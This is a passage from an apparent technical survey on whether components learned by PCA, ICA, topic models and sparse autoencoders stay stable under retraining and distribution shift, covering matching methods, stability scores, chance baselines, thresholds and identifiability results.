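# Stability of Learned Unsupervised Representations under Retraining and Distribution Shift

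## What is a learned unsupervised representation, and what can change in it?

An unsupervised learning method finds regularities in a large collection of examples, without labels such as "cat" or "spam", and turns them into a fixed set of components. It can then describe any input by a code, a list of numbers that gives the strength of each component in that input. The components and codes together form a learned representation. People use such representations to summarise archives by topic, to study the inner workings of neural networks, and to build classifiers whose decisions a person can interpret. In each case, someone looks at what a component responds to and names it. Everyone who later relies on the name assumes that it still refers to the same component.

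### How an input becomes a code

The older methods differ mainly in the form of the code. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular axes along which the data vary most, and the code is the input's position on each axis. Clustering sorts inputs into groups of similar items, and the code is the number of the input's group. A topic model such as latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) treats each topic as a probability distribution over words and each document as a mixture of topics, and the code is that mixture. Word embeddings give each word a list of numbers as its code, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts.

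The main case here is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which researchers apply to the inside of another neural network, the base model. When a language model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, the activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one). Single entries in that list seldom have a clear meaning. An SAE rewrites the whole list as a sum of a few components from a much larger dictionary. If h stands for the activations, the code z and the reconstruction ĥ are, in the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*,

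$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

Each row of the encoder matrix W_enc works as a detector for one component. Multiplied with h, and with a bias added, it yields a score, and the function σ sets most of the scores to zero. The scores that remain are the code. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction of one component, and the reconstruction adds up these directions, each multiplied by its entry in the code. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to make the following loss small:

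$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{reg}(z).$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity in the code, weighted by α. In a ReLU SAE, σ sets negative scores to zero and the penalty is the sum of the activations. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest scores, so it needs no penalty. In the main experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues, on the small language model GPT-2, each token's 768 activations become a code with 16,384 entries, at most 64 of them nonzero.

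This loss depends only on how well a few components rebuild h, so two dictionaries that do this equally well get the same loss, however different their components are. It includes no term for human concepts or for the result of an earlier run.

### A classifier on the code, and its auditor

A classifier can work on an input's code instead of the raw input. It usually multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built a detector of AI-written text this way in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to tell human from machine text, fitted SAEs to its activations at four layers, and recorded each component's highest activation in each document. Another language model then used sample texts to write a description of at most 20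 words for each component. To test each description, they had that model predict from it how strongly the component would activate on other texts. The final classifier used only components that scored well on this test.

An auditor of this detector gets a list of named reasons for its classifications. For peer reviews of conference papers, one of the components with the largest weights is described as "double colons following bolded markdown section headers". It was active in 11 human reviews and in more than 54,000 reviews written by GPT-4o. The word "thorough" counts towards machine authorship, and a sentence that opens with "I" counts against it. An auditor may well decide that a formatting habit is not fair grounds for accusing a reviewer, and remove that component. The auditor bases this decision on the description, but the classifier contains only a weight for component 4,800 of the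 SAE at layer 22. The audit is therefore useful only as long as the component with that number still behaves as described.

### Events that can alter the components

The mildest change is a new seed, which determines the random weights that training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changed only the seed, and got substantially different sets of components. They attribute this to the loss having many local optima, which are dictionaries that no small adjustment improves. Ordinary retraining probably changes the components more, since teams often reshuffle the data too. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, also kept the order fixed and note that this likely makes the runs easier to match.

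More training data, or different data, changes what the representation has to describe. Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Repeatability is not recovery* that even small changes that should matter little to a topic model, such as shuffling the corpus or removing rare words or a few documents, can produce very different topics.

Changing the dictionary size can change how finely the components divide things up. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) applied its own variant of sparse dictionary learning to CLIP, a model that relates images to text. A dictionary of about 3,000 components had one for golden retrievers. A dictionary four times as large, which also allowed more active components per image, had six corresponding components, for things such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. The ordinary ReLU and TopK SAEs in the same comparison kept a nearly identical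 retriever component at both sizes, so a larger dictionary does not split every component.

When the developer updates the base model, the owner of the SAE can either apply the existing SAE to the new model or train a new one. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses a frozen SAE to measure changes in the model. Because the SAE is fixed, any difference in the codes for the same text must come from the model. If the owner instead trains a new SAE on the updated model, the old and new dictionaries differ because of both the new model and the new training run. Measuring how much each contributed requires also retraining an SAE on the old model.

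Finally, the inputs may shift while everything else stays frozen, as when a detector trained on peer reviews is applied to school essays, or a model trained mostly on English is given text in another language. Every component keeps its direction, but problems can still arise. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) show that activations on unfamiliar inputs concentrate along different directions from those the dictionary was fitted to, so the components capture less of what the model is using.

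The names can also turn out to be wrong. Dugan and colleagues imagine a component that activates on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" never occurs in any other position in the data, the description "the word Tom" will get a perfect score when tested on that data. But the description was wrong from the start, which becomes visible only when new text has "Tom" in other positions and the component does not activate. When they informally checked a subset of their components, about half had descriptions that were too broad to some degree.

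### What may survive a change

A small example shows what can be lost when, by the usual measures, nothing is. Suppose that two axes describe restaurant reviews, one for remarks about food and one for remarks about service. A review with three remarks about food and one about service is the point (3, 1). Now turn both axes by 45 degrees. The new ones point along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the same review has the coordinates

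$$\frac{3+1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 2.83 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{-3+1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx -1.41.$$

Multiplying each new axis by its coordinate and adding the results gives (3, 1) again, so no information is lost. But the first new axis measures how much the review says about food and service together, and the second measures how far service outweighs food. A classifier that detects more than two remarks about food still works if someone refits it to recover the food count by subtracting the second coordinate from the first and multiplying by 0.71. An auditor looking for a single component that measures food will not find one.

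Rotating the two axes changes neither the reconstruction quality nor the subspace, which is the plane the axes span. Matching reconstruction quality is a weak test of stability. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve differential equations, points out that infinitely many dictionaries can reach the same reconstruction and sparsity, so different seeds may give different but equally valid decompositions. Matching subspaces is a stricter test, but a subspace can persist even when single components do not. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that components which almost never reappeared individually still spanned much the same subspaces from run to run.

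The codes have changed along with the individual directions, but they can also change when the directions stay the same. If a third component is added halfway between the two original axes, the point (1, 1) can be coded as either one unit of each original axis or 1.41 units of the new component. The dictionary alone does not determine which code an encoder will give. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, two SAE encoders can reconstruct equally well and still activate different components on the same inputs. Changes to the base model can also change the codes. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), the original SAE still reconstructed the activations accurately after a restrained form of fine-tuning, and most of its components remained in use, but with different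 weight on each.

The names are the least reliable part. A name can stay the same when the direction changes moderately. Paulo and Belrose list a pair of components from two runs with a similarity of 0.75, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, and both have descriptions about percent signs. Another pair, at 0.10, has one description about country names in US Supreme Court citations and one about characters inside longer words. But a name can also fail when the direction stays the same, as the "Tom" component shows. A plausible name also doesn't show that a component will reappear after retraining. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, and some descriptions still scored highly although few of the components reappeared under a new seed.

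Some differences between two dictionaries do not count as changes. The order of the components is arbitrary, so rearranging the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns in the same way leaves the SAE's function unchanged. In a ReLU SAE, doubling a component's encoder row and bias while halving its decoder column also leaves the function unchanged, although standard training prevents this rescaling by holding every direction at length 1. In PCA, reversing an axis and flipping the sign of its coordinate has no effect on the reconstruction. This does not carry over directly to ReLU and TopK SAEs, because their codes contain no negative numbers. In these SAEs, the opposite direction is a separate component, and trained dictionaries often contain both directions.

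A change that does not harm the representation can still break something built on it. After retraining, position 4,800 will almost certainly hold a different component, so a weight fitted to the old component would be meaningless when applied to the new one. Any comparison of two dictionaries therefore starts by pairing their components by similarity.

### Repeatability and recovery

A representation can be repeatable, meaning that it agrees between runs, without recovering the structure that generated the data. For example, running PCA twice on the same data gives the same perpendicular axes, but if the data has two causes that lie at 30 degrees to each other, those axes miss at least one of them both times. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) formalizes both repeatability and recovery. A model is statistically identifiable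 if all its best solutions yield the same representation, up to a small error and a simple transformation such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if they all match the hidden factors behind the data, with the same allowance.

Researchers measure recovery on simulated data, where the truth is known. Magsarjav and colleagues generated 50 collections of documents from ten known topics and fitted LDA 50 times to each, then repeated this for five kinds of topic. In most cases, topics from different fits resembled each other more than they resembled the true ones. When the true topics shared no words, LDA reliably found the leading words of each topic, but its estimates of the full word probabilities still agreed more across fits than with the true values.

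Choi and colleagues' results are compatible with this finding, though they seem at first to show the opposite. They built artificial activations from known directions and found that agreement between runs correlated strongly with closeness to the truth, at 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. This means that the more repeatable methods and settings tended to be more accurate, but all of them could still be less accurate than they are repeatable. The artificial activations were also sparse sums of directions, as an SAE assumes, and Choi and colleagues concede that real activations may not have that form.

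SAEs can also agree because they started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind researchers that this was true of every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection. They suspect that an earlier success in matching the components of these SAEs across neighbouring layers depended on the shared seed.

If SAE training runs disagree, they cannot all have found the true dictionary, which is why Nelson and colleagues call repeatability a prerequisite. But an individual component that fails to reappear may be either an accident of the seed or a real regularity that the next run missed. Paulo and Belrose found components that appeared in only one of nine runs and still had accurate descriptions, which suggests that each run may find a different part of what is there.

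## How is the stability of components measured?

The components of two independently trained dictionaries are in unrelated orders. Measuring stability therefore requires matching the components of one dictionary to those of the other, then scoring how well the pairs match. The choices made in both steps can make the same two dictionaries look fairly stable or quite unstable.

### Pairing the components

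Most comparisons use the components' directions, the decoder columns. The first step is to scale every direction to length 1, so that only its orientation counts. The cosine similarity of two directions a and b is then the sum of their entry-by-entry products:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

It runs from 1 for the same direction to −1 for the opposite one. Computing it for every component of dictionary A against every component of dictionary B gives a table. Here is one for two invented dictionaries with three components each:

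| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Nearest-neighbour matching takes the largest entry in each row. A1 and A2 both match B1, at 0.95 and 0.72, and A3 matches B3, at 0.50. With the usual threshold of 0.7, two of A's three components count as shared. Matching from B to A gives a different count, because the best matches for B1, B2 and B3 are 0.95, 0.69 and 0.50, so only one of B's components is shared. One-to-one matching uses each component of B only once. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the largest total similarity, which here is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.14. A2's match is now 0.69, just under the threshold, so only one of the three components is shared.

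Nearest-neighbour matching is enough to check whether anything like A2 still exists. It is riskier for carrying a classifier's weights over to the new dictionary, because B1 would have to stand in for both A1 and A2. In trained SAEs, the two methods seldom give different matches. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced nearest-neighbour matching with the Hungarian algorithm, the two sets of matched components had an intersection-over-union of 0.978. Nearest-neighbour matching is also much faster, since the running time of the Hungarian algorithm grows with the cube of the dictionary size. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, needed a few hours on a multi-core processor to match two dictionaries of 65,536 components with the Hungarian algorithm.

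Comparing only decoder columns ignores the encoder, which determines when a component is active. Paulo and Belrose therefore run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder columns. They call a component shared only if both runs give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this strict count and a looser one, the share of components whose best decoder match exceeds 0.7. It also counts a component as alive only if its own encoder and decoder directions have a cosine above 0.1. Filters like this can change a score by removing components that had little chance of matching, so scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same filters.

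Some studies take the absolute value of the cosine, ignoring its sign. Song and colleagues do so because their score comes from independent component analysis, where a component's sign is arbitrary. The sign matters in a ReLU or TopK SAE, so taking absolute values there can pair a component with one that points in the opposite direction.

Components can also be matched by their activations. *Beyond SAEs* recorded each component's average activation on each of 50,000 images and matched components by the similarity of these records. On all three consistency scores, the competing methods ranked in the same order as under decoder matching. This result comes from one image model with three seeds, but it suggests that how components are matched matters less for ranking methods than for counting shared components.

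Neither nearest-neighbour nor one-to-one matching handles a component that has split into two. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) uses optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement of mass. Each component can divide its activation energy among several components of the other dictionary, provided the totals on both sides add up. A retriever component could send part of its energy to "fur" and part to "muzzle shapes", whereas one-to-one matching would match it to only one and leave the other without its true partner.

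### From pairs to a score

The mean maximum cosine is the average of the nearest-neighbour similarities. In the example it is 0.72 starting from A and 0.71 starting from B. The pairwise mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) of Song and colleagues averages over the best one-to-one matching M instead. For two dictionaries with n components each,

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B)=\frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}|\cos(a_i,b_j)|,$$

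which gives 2.14/3, or 0.71. Despite its name, the coefficient compares directions and does not correlate any activations. With more than two runs, it is the average over all pairs of runs.

An average of 0.71 can come from one excellent match, one borderline match and one poor match, as here, or from three matches at 0.71. It can also hide poor matches among rare components. In one comparison by Song and colleagues, on the small language model Pythia-160M, the 127 least active components had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, against 0.96 for the 33 most active. Because the comparison covered about 16,000 pairs, the overall average would have dropped by only 0.004 even if none of the 127 had matched at all. The overall average is therefore almost useless to an auditor whose classifier relies on one of those rare components.

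Counting the components above a cosine threshold assesses each one separately, but it requires choosing a threshold. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is a loose standard when there are few dimensions. If the restaurant-review axes from the previous section are turned by 45 degrees, they have cosines of 0.707 with the originals. Both would count as shared, although no single axis measures food any more. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated directions almost never come that close, so a cosine of 0.7 is strong evidence that two components are related. It is weaker evidence that they have the same meaning, because only 49% of one component's squared length lies along the other.

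Some empirical evidence supports a threshold in this region. Paulo and Belrose found that the similarities of matched components form two groups, one high and one low, with the threshold between them. Song and colleagues had a language model describe the components of two runs and rate the similarity of each matched pair's descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3. Because the upper group includes every pair above 0.58, its average doesn't single out 0.7 as the threshold.

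With many runs, the question can be narrowed to a single component. Gerasimov and colleagues take one run as the anchor, compare it with N others, and estimate the reappearance probability of component i as

$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i^{(0)},e_j^{(k)}\big)\ge\theta\Big\}.$$

Here e is a decoder direction, run 0 is the anchor, θ is the threshold, and the indicator **1** equals 1 when run k contains a sufficiently close component. A component counts as stable if its estimate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. Applying these cutoffs takes many runs, and the main experiment has N = 95. With only two other runs, the estimate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and a component that truly reappears 80% of the time would get an estimate of 1 in 64% of such experiments.

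### Codes, subspaces and effects

All of these scores compare directions, but the previous section showed that codes can change while directions stay the same. To compare codes, one feeds the same inputs to both SAEs and correlates each component's activations in one run with each component's activations in the other. As before, one then finds the best one-to-one pairing and averages the absolute correlations. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces this mean correlation coefficient to 2016 work on recovering the true sources of a signal. It also describes a more lenient test, which predicts each true value from all the learned values together, so linear mixing does not lower the score. In the restaurant example, this test would give a perfect score because the food count is a weighted sum of the two new coordinates.

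Correlations have a weakness that cosines lack: they depend on which things happen to occur together in the data. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) works through a case with three true factors. A model recovers one of them perfectly, while its other two outputs are both equal mixtures of the remaining factors. If these two factors have correlation ρ, the score is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1+2\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}\right).$$

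This is 0.80 at ρ = 0 and 0.97 at ρ = 0.8, although the model mixes the factors the same way in both cases. Components from two SAE runs could look alike for the same reason if they represent topics that often appear in the same documents. Comparing components by the correlation of their codes therefore requires test inputs in which such topics also appear separately.

Subspace overlap measures whether a group of components spans similar directions in two runs, even if the individual components don't reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues take the directions of a group of components in one run, such as all the unstable ones, and find the r perpendicular axes that capture most of their variation. They then measure how well these axes capture the corresponding group in another run. The overlap would be perfect for the rotated restaurant axes. However, a high overlap can also occur by chance, because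 a random r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space captures, on average, r/d of any direction's squared length. The unstable components of GPT-2 had an effective dimension of around 60% of the full space. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of their squared length, so the informative comparisons are those at small r.

These measures don't test whether two matched components have the same effect on the base model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares the effect of removing a component in one run with the effect of removing its match in the other. It recommends reporting both the number of pairs that pass this output test and the number with high cosine similarity. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that pass rises from layer 6 to layer 11.

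| Score | What stays the same if it is high | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Mean maximum cosine | Most directions have a close neighbour | Several components may have the same neighbour |
| PW-MCC | Most directions have a partner of their own | Rare components barely affect it |
| Reappearance probability | One particular direction | The component may activate on different inputs |
| Correlation of codes | The activations on the test inputs | Co-occurring topics inflate it |
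| Subspace overlap | The space that a group of components spans | No single component need return |
| Output test | The effect of removing a component | It covers only the tested inputs |

All six rows are about repeatability. To test whether PW-MCC also tracks recovery, Song and colleagues generated data from 16 known directions in eight dimensions and trained SAEs with 16 components. Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth rose together and ended at similar values. When the SAE had 160 components for 80 true directions, agreement with the truth was 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77. Recovery requires one good match for each of the 80 true directions, while PW-MCC pairs all 160 components, including the spare ones that each run uses differently.

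### How well a random dictionary scores

A matching algorithm always returns the best pairs it can find, even between two dictionaries of random directions, so a score means little unless it is compared with the score expected by chance. For a single pair of random directions in m dimensions, the cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√m. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses this as a baseline for comparing text embeddings in 768 dimensions, where the standard deviation is 0.036 and more than 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine within 0.108 of zero.

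Matching picks the best of thousands of candidates, which raises the similarity expected by chance. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given component typically has a cosine of about 0.14. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) derived how the smallest angle among many random directions behaves. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, used similar reasoning to predict the mean maximum cosine of random dictionaries, and came within 0.03% of simulated values in 128 to 1,024 dimensions. For SAEs on a small 128-dimensional model that does arithmetic modulo 113, Liu reports a final score of 0.73, which is 2.44 times the chance level, so chance alone gives about 0.30. The average of about 0.35 that *PhysSAE* treats as low consistency would be well above chance in GPT-2 but only slightly above it in Liu's small model.

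Chance levels are highest in toy experiments with few dimensions. Among 16 random directions in eight dimensions, the closest one to any given direction typically has an absolute cosine of nearly 0.7 with it. One-to-one matching lowers this somewhat. In Song and colleagues' eight-dimensional test, TopK SAEs reached an agreement of 0.97 with the ground truth and ReLU SAEs reached 0.63, which on its own is little evidence of partial recovery.

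*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compared every stability score with the score of random dictionaries on the same measure. When SAEs were trained on stored activations with limited compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity of their decoder directions was still within 1.5% of chance. Reconstruction error alone therefore does not show whether training has run long enough to make the directions reproducible. Longer training made the directions agree more, but agreement in activations and effects lagged behind. The study also treated comparisons between seeds as dependent. Nine runs give 36 pairs, but each run appears in eight of them, so error bars that assume 36 independent measurements are too narrow.

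Liu observed the same delay over a full training run. On the arithmetic model, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), while agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. Training tricks can also produce temporary agreement. Restarting inactive components raised the score to 0.888 at epoch 10, above the eventual 0.73, before it fell below the level of runs without restarts. Comparison with a random baseline would not have shown that this agreement was temporary, since 0.888 is far above chance. It also would not reveal when runs agree because they started from the same weights.

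Another baseline replaces the trained base model with a randomly weighted one. Gerasimov and colleagues did this with GPT-2 and found many more stable components in the trained model over a wide range of matching thresholds. This control detects agreement that comes from the network's architecture or the SAE training procedure, which a comparison with random directions would miss.

### What a threshold does to the result

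Studies in which the true components are known often use a much stricter matching threshold than 0.7. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, required a cosine of at least 0.95, which is an angle of at most 18 degrees. None of 200 SAEs trained on artificial data recovered the full dictionary. Their reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median best cosine was between 0.5 and 0.7. The choice of threshold matters most when many components score close to it, so a threshold of 0.9 instead of 0.95 would make little difference here.

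In *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) drew 384 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and made each data point by adding three of them and scaling the result to length 1. They then trained SAEs with 1,024 components on this data, using three seeds that changed both the starting weights and the sampled data. Each feature's score was its largest absolute cosine with any component, and a feature counted as recovered if its score reached 0.927, which corresponds to an angle of 22 degrees. The threshold comes from a formula in earlier work, based on how close the true features lie to one another.

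After 10,000 training steps, the three SAEs had recovered 25%, 33% and 22% of the 384 features at a score threshold of 0.927. They differed much more in which features they had recovered: 213 features (55%) were recovered by at least one SAE but not by all three. One pair of runs disagreed about 134 features, although their totals differed by only 12. The average score, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was between 0.901 and 0.907 in all three runs. Because these averages were so close to the threshold, small changes in a feature's score were enough to change whether it counted as recovered. At a threshold of 0.8, every run recovered more than 97% of the features.

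The cutoff also exaggerated a change during training. Between steps 5,000 and 10,000, the share of features recovered fell from about two thirds to about a quarter, while the average score fell only from 0.93 to 0.90. The average summarizes a whole dictionary better, but it doesn't show whether a particular feature was recovered. It can also stay steady while many features' scores change, because gains for some offset losses for others. Reporting each feature's score, or the share recovered at several cutoffs, preserves that information.

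Tajfar and Tajfar also proved certificates: conditions under which a feature that one dictionary recovers must also count as recovered by another. Take the component of dictionary A that best matches the feature, with score c, and find its closest counterpart in dictionary A′, ignoring sign. If e is the distance between these two directions at length 1, the counterpart's score can be lower by at most e. So for a threshold t,

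$$c-e\ge t\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{the feature is also recovered in } A'.$$

With a score of 0.97 and a threshold of 0.927, the distance between a component and its counterpart may be at most 0.043, or about 2.5 degrees. Adding angles gives a sharper bound, because the component is 14 degrees from the feature and the limit is 22, so its counterpart may be up to 8 degrees away. Similar conditions guarantee that an unrecovered feature stays unrecovered.

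The certificates were never wrong, and they were informative when the second dictionary was a slightly perturbed copy of the first. At one moderate noise level, the angle version certified about 96 of the 384 features as recovered, while the distance version certified none. Neither version certified any feature as recovered between independently trained dictionaries. The certificates that a feature stays unrecovered added nothing beyond the second dictionary's own scores.

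The certificate of recovery fails because it must allow for the worst case. Two components that lie 15 degrees to either side of a feature both recover it, but they are 30 degrees apart. The certificate uses only the distance between them, so it must allow for the second component being 30 degrees farther from the feature than the first. Even between two stages of the same training run, the components near a feature typically had their closest counterpart 21 to 22 degrees away, while a typical feature was only 3 to 5 degrees from the threshold. The simplest certificate of non-recovery fails because it uses the largest gap between any component and its closest counterpart. Across seeds that gap was about 1.2, but a score can fall short of the threshold by at most 0.927. All of these certificates also require the finished second dictionary. A guarantee made before retraining would require a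 limit on how far the components can move, which Tajfar and Tajfar leave as an open problem.

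## When do the data determine the components?

For PCA, we can calculate in advance a limit on how far the components can move in a retraining. This limit depends on how much the variances along the axes differ. No general limit is known for SAEs. Whether the data determine the components of a sparse dictionary depends on other properties of the data, mainly which components occur together.

### Gaps between variances

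PCA starts from the covariance matrix, which has the variance of each measurement on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of measurements elsewhere. The axes are the eigenvectors of this matrix, and the variance along each axis is its eigenvalue. Suppose that two measurements have variances a and b and no covariance, so that the axes point along the measurements. If a second sample has the same variances but a covariance of c, the axes turn by an angle θ with

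$$\tan 2\theta=\frac{2c}{a-b}.$$

With variances of 1.01 and 0.99, a covariance of 0.01 makes the right-hand side equal to 1, and the axes turn by 22.5 degrees. With variances of 2 and 1, the same covariance turns them by about 0.6 degrees.

Chance can easily produce such a covariance. For two independent Gaussian measurements with variances near 1, the covariance in a sample of n points has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 points. Reducing the typical error to one degree would take about eight million points if the variances are 1.01 and 0.99, but only about 6,600 if they are 2 and 1. If the variances are equal, no sample is large enough, because the cloud of points is round and any two perpendicular axes fit it equally well.

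The Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970 extends this to any number of dimensions. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that is easier to apply. Let Σ and Σ̂ be two covariance matrices, let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of Σ, and let θ be the angle between the j-th axes of the two matrices. Then

$$\sin\theta\le\frac{2\,\|\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\|_{op}}{\min(\lambda_{j-1}-\lambda_j,\ \lambda_j-\lambda_{j+1})}.$$

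The sine of the angle is at most twice the size of the change in the covariance matrix, divided by the gap between this axis's variance and the nearest other variance. The size of the change is the largest factor by which the difference between the two matrices can stretch a vector, which is 0.01 in the example. For variances of 2 and 1, the bound is 0.02, or about 1.1 degrees, which is twice the actual turn. For variances of 1.01 and 0.99, the bound is 1, which allows any angle because a sine is never larger than 1.

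The classical version compares eigenvalues of one matrix with eigenvalues of the other, so it requires both samples. Yu and colleagues' version takes the gap from only one matrix. Anyone with a fitted PCA can therefore calculate, before collecting a second sample, that an axis with a gap of 1 cannot turn by more than 10 degrees unless the covariance matrix changes by at least 0.087.

The theorem also applies to groups of axes, where its bound depends only on the gaps between the variances inside the group and those outside it. If a third measurement has a variance of 0.1, a change of size 0.01 tilts the plane of the first two axes by less than 2 degrees, even though the two axes may turn freely within that plane.

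### Rotations that leave the data unchanged

PCA determines its components when the gaps between eigenvalues are wide, partly because it requires perpendicular axes ordered by variance. Reconstruction alone determines only the subspace they span, as Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* for a linear autoencoder with few components and no sparsity.

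Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to single out one set of directions by assuming that the data mix independent causes. In its linear form, x = As, where the entries of s are the independent factors and A is an unknown mixing matrix. This assumption does not help if the factors are Gaussian. For two Gaussian factors with variance 1, the joint density is

$$p(s_1,s_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2},$$

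which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation R preserves that distance, so the rotated factors Rs are again independent Gaussians with variance 1. And because As = (ARᵀ)(Rs), the matrix ARᵀ with the rotated factors produces exactly the same data. Even infinitely many examples could not show which factors were the original ones.

Most other distributions do determine the axes. Two independent factors that are uniform between −1 and 1 fill a square. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the coordinates are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, because when one is at its maximum of 1.41, the other has to be zero. ICA looks for axes along which the coordinates are independent. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that these axes are unique, apart from order, sign and scale, if at most one factor is Gaussian. One Gaussian factor is allowed because the ambiguity arises only when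 two can be rotated into each other.

If the mixing can be nonlinear, independence is no longer enough to determine the components. For example, two independent factors that are uniform between 0 and 1 might have the values 0.84 and 0.50. Converting each to the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian gives (1, 0), turning the axes by 45 degrees gives (0.71, −0.71), and converting back gives (0.76, 0.24). Over the whole data set, the new factors are just as independent and uniform as the old ones, but each depends on both old factors. A flexible model can undo the conversion in its decoder, so both sets fit the data equally well. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that nonlinear ICA has no unique solution in general.

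Hyvärinen and colleagues later found ways around this that use extra information, such as the time at which each example occurred. Suppose two Gaussian factors both have variance 1 in the morning, but variances of 4 and 1 in the afternoon. The morning data look the same under any rotation. In the afternoon data, the factors along axes turned by 45 degrees have a covariance of 1.5, so they are not independent. Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) extended this idea to variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress an input into a short, noisy code and rebuild the input from it. Their guarantee requires an additional observed variable, such as a time or a class label. Given its value, the factors must be independent, and their distributions must change in enough different ways across values.

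### An impossibility theorem and 12,000 models

In the late 2010s many researchers trained variational autoencoders without such extra information. They wanted disentangled codes, in which each entry follows one factor behind the images, such as an object's position or colour. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this cannot work in general. Take two or more independent factors z whose distribution has a density. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z and

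$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j}\neq 0\quad\text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j,$$

so that a change in any old factor changes every new one. The uniform example above is a case with two factors. Each such f gives a second model that generates the same images from the new factors. A learning method that sees only the images cannot tell the two models apart, so its code must mix the factors of at least one of them. Locatello and colleagues do not conclude that the task is hopeless in practice. Real data may have structure that a well-chosen method can use, but the theorem shows that success depends on assumptions about both the method and the data.

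They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods with six penalty strengths each, on seven image data sets with 50 seeds. They scored the models with six measures of how well a code separates the known factors. The method explained 37% of the variance in these scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. With a lucky seed, a model with a poor setting often scored higher than a model with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

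Without labels, there was no reliable way to pick out the good runs. Reconstruction error and similar scores showed no consistent relation to disentanglement. Settings that worked best with one seed matched or beat a randomly chosen model in 81% of trials on the same data set and measure, but in only 59% on a different data set.

This experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The models were small, with codes of ten numbers, and the images showed simple shapes, toys and cars. The scores measure how well the models recovered known factors, so they do not show how often a particular component reappeared. The theorem also does not directly apply to SAEs. It requires a distribution with a density, but most entries in an SAE's code are exactly zero, and a distribution with so many exact zeros has no density.

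### How sparsity fixes the directions

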